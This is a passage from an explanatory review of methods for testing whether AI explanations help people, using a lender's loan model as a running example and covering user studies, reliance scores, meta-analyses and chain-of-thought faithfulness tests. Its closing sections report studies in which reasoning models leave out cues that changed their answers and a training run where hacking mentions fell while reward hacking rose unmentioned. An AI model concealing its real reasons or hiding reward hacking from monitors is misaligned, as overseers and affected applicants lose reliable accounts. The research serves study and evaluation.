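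They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. Each participant studied five pictures with a classifier's outputs, predicted its output for seven new pictures, and then did this twice more. Explanations appeared only during study. The researchers measured the usefulness of six heatmap methods as

usefulness = accuracy with explanations / accuracy without explanations

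The results depended on the pictures. For a classifier that told wolves from huskies by their backgrounds, the best method scored 1.34 and raised accuracy in the last round from 63% to 84%. For leaves from two plant families, the best methods scored 1.13. For kit foxes and red foxes, no method helped. Heatmaps that didn't depend on the classifier scored between 0.94 and 1.02, so extra attention doesn't explain the gains.

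Colin and colleagues think the fox heatmaps failed because they show where to look but not what matters there. A highlighted ear is little help if both kinds of fox have similar ears. Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked alike, which fits this explanation. But the study compared only three pairs of classes, and the pairs differed in other ways too. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the same criticism of heatmaps over chest X-rays.

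The methods' faithfulness scores on a deletion test did not predict how useful the methods were to people, though the faults of deletion tests described earlier may partly explain this.

### Rules and weights in a 2026 experiment

Newer experiments examine how people use an explanation as well as whether it helps. In *Rules or Weights*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed 340 people a neural network's decisions about wine quality or mushroom edibility. Some participants got a list of weights approximating the network, some a small decision tree, and others a mixture. Each participant predicted the network's decision 40 times, then tried 40 times to reverse a decision by changing one input. They could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others. The network gave each of its two answers in half of the cases, so guessing would score 50% on the predictions.

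With the tree in view, people correctly predicted 79% of the decisions about mushrooms and 75% of those about wine. When they had to remember it, both figures fell to 64%. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, which suggests that people remember weights more easily than branches. Neither format was always better. For mushrooms, people did better seeing the tree than seeing the weights (79% against 66%). For wine, people who had to remember the explanation did better with weights (72% against 64%).

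Reversing an output was much harder. For wine, people succeeded in 44% of attempts with weights and 27% with the tree. Random guessing would not succeed half the time here, because participants had to choose both an input and a new value for it. In earlier interviews with 24 students, some repeated a change they had made before, even though it might not suit the new case.

The lender should let participants who play applicants keep the letter in front of them, as real applicants would at home. Loan officers may see an explanation of the model once during training and then work from memory, so the lender should hide it when testing them.

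Every group in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether either format is better than no explanation. Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed questions checking that they understood the display. That is reasonable when comparing formats, but a lender can't exclude applicants who misread its letter, so the published accuracies are probably higher than ordinary readers would achieve.

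### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Hase and Bansal's results give no reason to replace tests of understanding with people's ratings of explanations, although asking for ratings is easier. In their table, the composite explanations received the second-highest rating for the income model but produced almost no improvement. Across individual answers about that model, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. Hase and Bansal note that this doesn't prove ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

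Buçinca and colleagues showed that ratings can also depend on the task. They ran two online experiments in which a simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage. It explained its answers with either photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations.

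| | Photographs of similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when judging the food | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgments when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who judged the food preferred the AI that listed ingredients and trusted it more, but they caught more of its mistakes when it showed photographs. A developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the explanation that left more errors uncorrected. The prediction task would not have helped the developer choose, because it showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations.

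The prediction task also may not have measured much understanding of the AI. Participants were told the true fat content, and the AI was right on 75% of the plates, so anyone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, well above the participants' 64%. The task's failure to predict the results of the second experiment is therefore weaker evidence against well-controlled simulation tests.

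More generally, Buçinca and colleagues caution that predicting an AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. In a third study, 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction task had. This fits their argument, since talking about the explanations may have made participants pay closer attention, but the group was very small. A simulation test can therefore support a claim that people are able to understand an explanation, but not a claim that they will use it at work.

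Deceptive explanations can even get higher ratings. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether applicants consider a letter insulting or too long to read.

### Language models as participants

Some researchers now give these tests to language models instead of people. Earlier, *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained simpler algorithms to take the participant's place and compared their results with Hase and Bansal's, among others. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one published experiment with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched people better than others.

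The broadest evidence in favour comes from *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026), which adapted five published experiments for 14 language models. For most of the experiments, it compared how the models and the original participants ranked the explanations, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over the five experiments, the models' scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.88, with a mean of 0.65.

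Those scores are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the experiments compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three items has a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human ranking half the time. The experiment closest to a test of understanding taught people to predict blood alcohol levels. Eight of the 14 models matched the human ranking exactly, compared with the one in six expected by chance. But the human groups' scores were 59%, 61% and 64%, close enough that another group of people might have produced a different ranking.

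A model that did well on one experiment could fail on another. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human rankings perfectly in two of the experiments with three conditions, but scored −0.5 in the third such experiment, which tested whether explanations help people improve a model.

One of the five experiments measured how willing people would be to make the changes needed to get a loan. All 14 language models gave larger changes lower willingness ratings, as the human participants had. However, the original materials were unavailable, so Kenny and colleagues measured how closely each model's ratings followed the size of the change, not whether they matched people's ratings of the same changes. A model could therefore score highly by rating changes more consistently than any real borrower would.

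Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models can do well on a simulation test without using the explanation. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that identifies emotions. The language models matched the classifiers more than 70% of the time on several datasets when given only the task description and the names of the possible answers. Always giving the true answer would have matched the classifiers 50% of the time, so the language models must have shared many of the classifiers' mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

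An earlier framework, *ConSim* (2025), replaced the names of the answers with labels such as "Class 1" to try to prevent this. Poché and colleagues then tested an explanation that only revealed which name belonged to which label, and it beat every real method. In a loan test with outputs labelled A and B, the equivalent explanation would be "B means refusal", which would help a language model answer correctly without teaching it anything about income, debt or late payments.

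The language models in this study were fairly small and did not reason before answering. Stronger ones may make better use of explanations, but they can also solve more tasks without them. In a text task, Kenny and colleagues found that the language models did so well without explanations that explanations could help little. A capable language model that receives letter B will do the arithmetic correctly, but the lender learns nothing from this about applicants who find the arithmetic hard.

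Rawshan and colleagues built a simulation of a reader who forgets, gets tired of calculating and takes shortcuts. Its accuracy correlated at 0.91 with people's accuracy across the twelve conditions of the prediction task, and at 0.72 when the task was to reverse an output. But the researchers had fitted the simulation to those same people's answers, so it has not yet been shown to predict how people will respond to a new explanation.

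Kenny and colleagues and *ConSim* both say that simulated participants don't replace real ones. Using simulated participants can also save little money, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one set of pictures with real people at about $50. Language models are more useful for checking the test itself. Before recruiting anyone, the lender can give a language model the questions without the letter. If the model answers a question correctly more often than guessing would, people may be able to answer it without the letter too, and the lender should rewrite it.

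## Testing whether people decide better

A loan officer who can predict the model's output may still approve the wrong loans, so a lender that claims its explanations improve decisions has to measure whether decisions improve. To do that, it needs cases where it knows the right answer and a way to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the model's advice.

### Four groups to compare

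Suppose the lender takes 100 past loans and knows which borrowers repaid. It counts a decision as correct if it approves a borrower who repaid or refuses one who didn't. With invented results, the test might look like this:

| Who decides | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Loan officers alone | 70 |
| The model alone | 80 |
| Loan officers who see the model's recommendation | 78 |
| Loan officers who see the recommendation and an explanation | 79 |

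The last row improves on the first by 9 decisions, of which 8 came from the recommendation and 1 from the explanation. A developer who compared only those two rows could advertise the full improvement. The second row is the easiest to obtain, because the lender only has to run the model, and in this example it shows that the officers would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

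Many studies leave out a comparison or ignore an inconvenient one. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of automatically generated explanations. People with the AI's help did not outperform the AI alone in any of them. In a study about predicting people's incomes, participants working alone were right 65% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 73%. The explanations had seemed useful because the researchers compared people who had the AI's help with people working unaided.

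### Scoring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It differs from trust, which is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't much trust, and may trust a system simply because it agrees with them. Asking loan officers how much they trust the model therefore doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately.

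To score reliance, the lender sorts the decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the officer followed it. These counts match the results above:

| The model's recommendation | Followed, no explanation | Overridden, no explanation | Followed, with explanation | Overridden, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (80 files) | 72 | 8 | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong (20 files) | 14 | 6 | 17 | 3 |

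appropriate reliance = (right advice followed + wrong advice overridden) / all decisions

With the explanation, the officers' score rises from 78% to 79%, but they override only 3 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 6. The explanation made them agree with the model more often, whether or not it was right, and the score rose because the model was usually right. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 80%. The lender should therefore report the two rows separately.

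*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice by type of data. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

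Even the separate rows don't show how much the advice changed anybody's mind. An officer who "follows" a recommendation to approve may have intended to approve anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and another one afterwards. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two measures for this design:

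relative AI reliance = (wrong first decisions corrected after right advice) / (all wrong first decisions that met right advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first decisions kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first decisions that met wrong advice)

Suppose that, of the loan officers' 70 correct first decisions, 60 were on files where the model was right and 10 were on files where it was wrong. The model was also right on 20 files that the officers first got wrong. Without an explanation, the officers followed right advice on 72 files. They had already agreed with the model on 60 of these, so those files provide no information about reliance. They corrected their first decisions on the other 12, so their relative AI reliance is 12/20 = 0.6. They kept 6 of the 10 correct decisions that the model contradicted, so their relative self-reliance is 6/10 = 0.6.

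Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also changes the task and can change the result, as in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. If a lender's officers normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a file, they should see it then in the test too.

Casolin and colleagues used these measures with 274 participants, who received advice alone or with an explanation that showed important features, similar examples, or both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. Participants relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, although examples also seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

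### An experiment with equally good partners

Bansal and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had given explanations little chance to help. If an AI is much more accurate than the person, the person has few opportunities to correct it and does best by copying its answers. So they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

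The researchers recruited more than 1,600 people online and analysed about 100 in each group. Some worked alone, and others saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the review tasks. Participants learned after each item whether they had been right. For the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which participants could not earn just by copying the AI because it was right 84% of the time.

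On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when an explanation was added. People and the AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never significantly improved on showing just the AI's answer and confidence. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

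Book reviews were an exception, because the same kind of explanation improved participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

They also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. To decide more accurately, people who doubt the AI's answer must also be able to work out a better one.

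The confidence figure makes this a demanding comparison, since people can already use it to judge when to be careful. A lender that can show its officers a reliable probability of default should show it to the group without explanations. Otherwise, the lender may attribute to the explanation a benefit that a single number could provide.

### The average effect across studies

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. To put different studies on one scale, a meta-analysis usually divides the difference between two groups by how widely individual scores vary:

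effect size = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

AI advice with explanations had a moderate average effect of 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support, and an effect of 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects would be gains of about 5 points and 1 point.

Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or dropping participants after assignment. Explanations had an effect of 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.15. That interval is consistent with a small average benefit but makes a large one unlikely.

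The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag's studies measured whether people classified cases correctly, but an applicant who reads a counterfactual wants to know how to get a different result. A lender therefore can't conclude from these figures that any type of explanation will do for applicants.

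In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. Across 106 experiments, the combinations did worse on average (an effect of −0.23), although they did much better than people alone (0.64). Neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed the results.

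The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore advice.

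The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. AI has become much stronger since, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. But if the law or the bank's own policy requires a person to decide, the practical comparison is with people working alone, and the combinations did well against them.

### Learning from outcomes

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these averages are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants were told the correct answer after each case.

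Berger and colleagues define "synergy" as the combination's performance minus that of the better partner alone. With explanations, synergy was 0.30 when people received this feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against results.

This idea is plausible but not yet established. The positive figure is based on 24 results, and its 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The evidence is also correlational. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues got results in the same direction when they adjusted for other study characteristics one at a time, but they also call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

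Synergy can also occur without explanations, so finding it doesn't show that an explanation helped. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every item and found as much synergy without explanations as with them.

Lenders would find it especially hard to give such feedback. A borrower may take years to repay or default, and a refused applicant never does either, so an officer cannot find out whether a refusal was a mistake. The lender could train officers on old loans with known outcomes, but these include only applicants who were approved.

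### How many people a test needs

An experiment needs far more participants to detect a small effect than a moderate one. For two equally large groups, a standard approximation is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect size²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means that the test will detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. Haag's averages give these numbers:

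| Effect to detect | Effect size | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation, compared with no support | 0.52 | 58 |
| Explanation, compared with advice alone | 0.09 | 1,940 |
| The same, without high-risk studies | 0.07 | 3,200 |

A study with 60 people in each group can therefore show that a system with explanations helps, but it has little chance of showing whether the explanations contributed. With about 100 people per group, Bansal and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 or more. They found no significant benefit, which is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against one of 0.09.

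Few lenders employ 3,880 loan officers, so each officer could instead review some files with explanations and others without. Differences between officers would then not affect the comparison. But officers may apply what they learned from the explanations to the files without them, which is why Haag excluded studies of this kind. More files per officer make each officer's score more precise, but 50 decisions by one person are not equivalent to decisions by 50 people.

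Before recruiting anyone, the lender should decide how large a gain in accuracy would be worthwhile. If its officers review 100,000 applications a year, an extra percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more correct decisions, which could justify a large study. But if reading the explanation adds a minute to each file, the officers will also spend more than 1,600 extra hours a year on reviews.

### Professionals with real cases

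Most evidence on appropriate reliance comes from people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. Two connected studies of fraud detection are among the more realistic tests, because professional analysts reviewed real online purchases that a working model had flagged as uncertain.

The earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), tested three analysts, who were right 62% of the time when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to 51%. When they also saw an explanation, it was between 57% and 60%, depending on the explanation method. The explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

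Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts and made it more like their job. Half of the purchases in the earlier sample were fraudulent, but the new sample kept the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could also pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. The researchers added two kinds of sham explanation, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

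They replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the shop. A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the purchase price, and a blocked honest purchase as 0.8 times. Each row of the results covers 500 transactions per method:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 77% | 79 |
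| Data and model score | 8.9% | 82% | 51 |
| Data, score and one of three real explanations | 9.7–11.6% | 81–83% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 83% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81% | 62 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but lost revenue hardly changed because they mainly blocked fewer honest customers and caught no more fraud. Real explanations slowed them down without significantly improving any measure of their decisions, and they decided about as well with sham explanations. Even so, the analysts reported more confidence with real explanations. They said they were sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions with an explanation, compared with 24% with the score alone.

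Three analysts are too few to represent the profession. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the time the sham ones appeared. The study is most useful as a model, since a lender could easily copy its sham explanations and cost measure. Approving a borrower who defaults usually costs a lender much more than refusing one who would have repaid.

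Studies of clinicians raise similar problems. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a study in which five anaesthetists used recordings of past operations to predict which patients would run short of oxygen. They predicted better with a model and its SHAP explanations than from their own knowledge. But no group saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the prediction, the explanation or both helped. According to Bansal and colleagues' summary of the study, the model alone did better than the doctors who used it. Casolin and colleagues cite another clinical study, which found no significant difference in how often people accepted the AI's recommendations when these were explained with attributions rather than examples.

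### Whether participants could have known better

Researchers often call people who follow wrong advice over-reliant. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that this criticism is justified only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that had found fault with people's choices, and only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition.

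The best decision depends on the probability of each outcome and on what each one is worth. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender €1,000 and a default costs €4,000. If p is the probability of repayment, the lender should approve when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 4,000

which means when p is above 0.8. An officer who correctly estimates it at 0.75 should refuse. Three in four such borrowers would have repaid, so a researcher who scored the officer by outcomes would mark most of these sensible refusals as mistakes. Participants who haven't heard about the €4,000 cannot know where to draw the line, and may reasonably draw it in different places.

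The same criticism applies to scores that measure appropriate reliance. If the model is right on 80 files in 100 and nothing in the files indicates which 20 it got wrong, the best strategy is to follow it every time. In the two-by-two table, this would count as 20 cases of over-reliance.

Hullman and colleagues still accept that if researchers assign people to groups at random, a difference in accuracy shows that the explanation had an effect. Their objection therefore doesn't affect Haag's average of 0.09, though it invalidates many claims that people used the advice badly.

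The remedy is mostly better instructions. Participants need to know how common each outcome is, or receive a probability that already accounts for this, and they need to know how much each kind of mistake counts against them. Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying participants by the same rule that researchers use to score them, which only 7 of the 39 studies did. Asking participants for a probability as well as a decision can help show whether they misjudged the risk or estimated it well but still chose badly.

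Researchers should also calculate in advance how well an ideal participant could do with and without the explanation. In the loan model, an officer who can already see the income, debt, late payments and score learns nothing new from an explanation, though it may save some arithmetic. The explanation is more valuable when the officer has relevant information that the model doesn't use. For example, the file may contain a note that our applicant paid late because of a hospital stay. If the explanation shows that the late payment lowered the score by 8 points, the officer can see that this payment alone caused the refusal. A test that uses only files without such notes would miss the cases where the explanation is most likely to help.

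### Explanations written by people

For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tested human-made explanations, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, and chose the most convincing phrases themselves. Participants rated the AI's help more highly with these explanations, but their decisions weren't significantly better than with the automatic ones.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reached a different result with newer technology. Participants answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of its answers were right. Some participants also saw an explanation by the language model, and others saw one that Bansal and colleagues had prepared:

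| What participants saw | Correct answers | Right advice followed | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Advice and human-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Advice and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, unlike the explanations in most earlier experiments. The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The human-written explanations were also a weak standard of comparison, because Bansal and colleagues had shortened them to two sentences at most and had themselves written the arguments for wrong answers.

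The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles. When Cohen and colleagues revealed the help in stages, 27 participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve at that stage. A separate group that saw the language model's explanations for such puzzles corrected just 16% of its wrong answers.

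A likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a text against the text, while a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify. This fits experiments that Casolin and colleagues cite, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand. The language model's explanations may therefore have helped by teaching people about the question, even if they did not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

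The lender could ask an experienced officer to write explanations for some of the test files, using the same information and length limit as the automatic ones. If only the officer's explanations improve decisions, the lender has a reason to look for a better method. If neither kind does, the files may contain too little information to reveal the model's mistakes, and another explanation method is unlikely to help.

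## Testing explanations of language models

The loan formula produces only a score, so a person or a separate program has to write the letter. A language model can both make the decision and write the letter. If the lender gives it an application and asks for a decision with reasons, it might return a refusal and a fluent paragraph about debt and late payments. But it learned to write by predicting text, so it can give the reasons that usually accompany a refusal even when something else led to this one.

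Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call models trained to produce a lot of it reasoning models. The user often sees only the final answer. The chain of thought is more plausibly faithful than a justification written afterwards, because the model uses it as input when producing the answer. Researchers still have to test whether it leaves out or misstates what influenced the answer.

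### Adding a cue that changes the answer

The most common test introduces a known cause and checks whether the stated reasons mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, follows these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to one of the wrong answers.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
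4. Count how many of these have a chain of thought that acknowledges the cue.

acknowledgement rate = (switched cases that acknowledge the cue) / (all switched cases)

Papers usually call this the faithfulness rate. The lender could take 200 loan files that the model approves and add the note "A senior colleague thinks we should refuse." If the model now refuses 50 of them, and the explanations for 15 of those refusals mention the colleague, the rate is 30%. The lender should also run the unchanged files a second time, because a language model can answer the same question differently. If 5 approvals turn into refusals without the note, about 5 of the 50 refusals may have had nothing to do with it.

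Young traces the test to Turpin and colleagues (2023). They gave models hard reasoning tasks with biasing features, such as an answer attributed to an expert or a pattern in the positions of the answers. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention the features.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of cue. According to Young, when a cue had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete. Chen and colleagues also studied training that led models to exploit cues more often, and found that the models' reasoning mentioned this less than 2%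 of the time.

### The rates measured in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. The five text cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate was lowest for Seed-1.6-Flash (39.7%) and highest for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (89.9%). A model's size did not predict its rate.

The results also depended on the cue and on the method used to judge the reasoning. The Sonnet judge in this table is a language model that Young asked whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The combined classifier searches for keywords first and sends the remaining cases to three other language models.

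| What the cue claims | Switched cases | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, combined classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
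| Someone took this answer from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The disagreement is largest in the professor row, probably because a chain of thought can mention a professor without indicating that the model relied on one. Similarly, a loan explanation could mention the colleague's opinion but attribute the refusal entirely to debt. That explanation would pass a keyword search but mislead the applicant.

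Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports an overall rate of 74.4% with a keyword search alone, 82.6% with the combined classifier and 69.7% with the Sonnet judge. The choice of judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 with the combined classifier and seventh with the Sonnet judge. Young compared the judges with each other but not with human labels, so the study can't show which is right.

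This also makes it hard to tell whether models have improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's Sonnet judge, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported, but Young's cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. A lender comparing two models should test both with the same cues and the same judge.

A borrower would usually receive only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword analysis, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, though a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The borrower is equally uninformed in both cases, so the lender should run the cue test on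 the text it will send.

### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A language model spreads its computation over a huge number of parameters, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. They argue that failing to mention the cue doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

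They first reproduced the usual result with three small language models. In at least 80% of the switched cases, the reasoning did not mention the cue. They then applied other tests to these cases. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. More than 20% of the chains of thought passed in many of the settings, and 60% did in one. In another test, they retrained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and counted the explanation as faithful if unlearning any step changed the answer. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations they could test passed.

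These results show that the reasoning often affects the answer, but an invented argument can affect it too. Suppose the colleague's note makes the model more likely to write "This level of debt is worrying", and that sentence makes a refusal more likely. Deleting the sentence could reverse the decision, so the explanation would pass the test, even though it wouldn't tell the applicant that the refusal began with the colleague's note. Consistent with this, Zaman and Srivastava found in their causal analysis that an unmentioned cue can influence the answer partly through the chain of thought.

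They also asked whether a model would mention the cue if it had more attempts. For each question they generated 128 responses and calculated

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of responses that switched to the suggested answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The result is the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model reached almost 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With cues hidden in metadata or in visual markings, extra attempts made little difference.

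Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase for the professor as a sign of incompleteness. But if each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention about 90% of the time. An applicant gets only one letter, so the rate for a single attempt is the one that matters to them.

An explanation that doesn't mention something that changed the decision is incomplete, though the reasons it gives may still be true. How serious the omission is depends on what the explanation is for. A refusal letter that omits a decisive reason has failed even if everything in it is true. US credit law, for instance, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. For a developer who reads chains of thought to look for misconduct, an incomplete record can still be useful if it reveals problems often enough, as Young notes in summarising earlier work.

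The cue test also provides little information about the reasons the explanation does give. The lender can check those as it would for any other model, by removing a stated reason from the file, but it should run the model several times because the answers vary.

*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a more detailed check for finding where a cue takes effect. The researcher restarts the model many times from each of several points in its chain of thought and records how the distribution of final answers shifts. This can distinguish a cue that changes how the model frames the question at the start from one that adds a slight bias at every step. In the second case, an auditor could read every sentence of the explanation without finding a fault.

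### When training changes the reasoning text

Training can also widen the gap between what a model writes and what it does. During training, a program scores the model's output, and the model can get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that does nothing except pass the tests.

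Google published an example in October 2026, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to safety for a new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training acts on the written reasoning as well as on the solution. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

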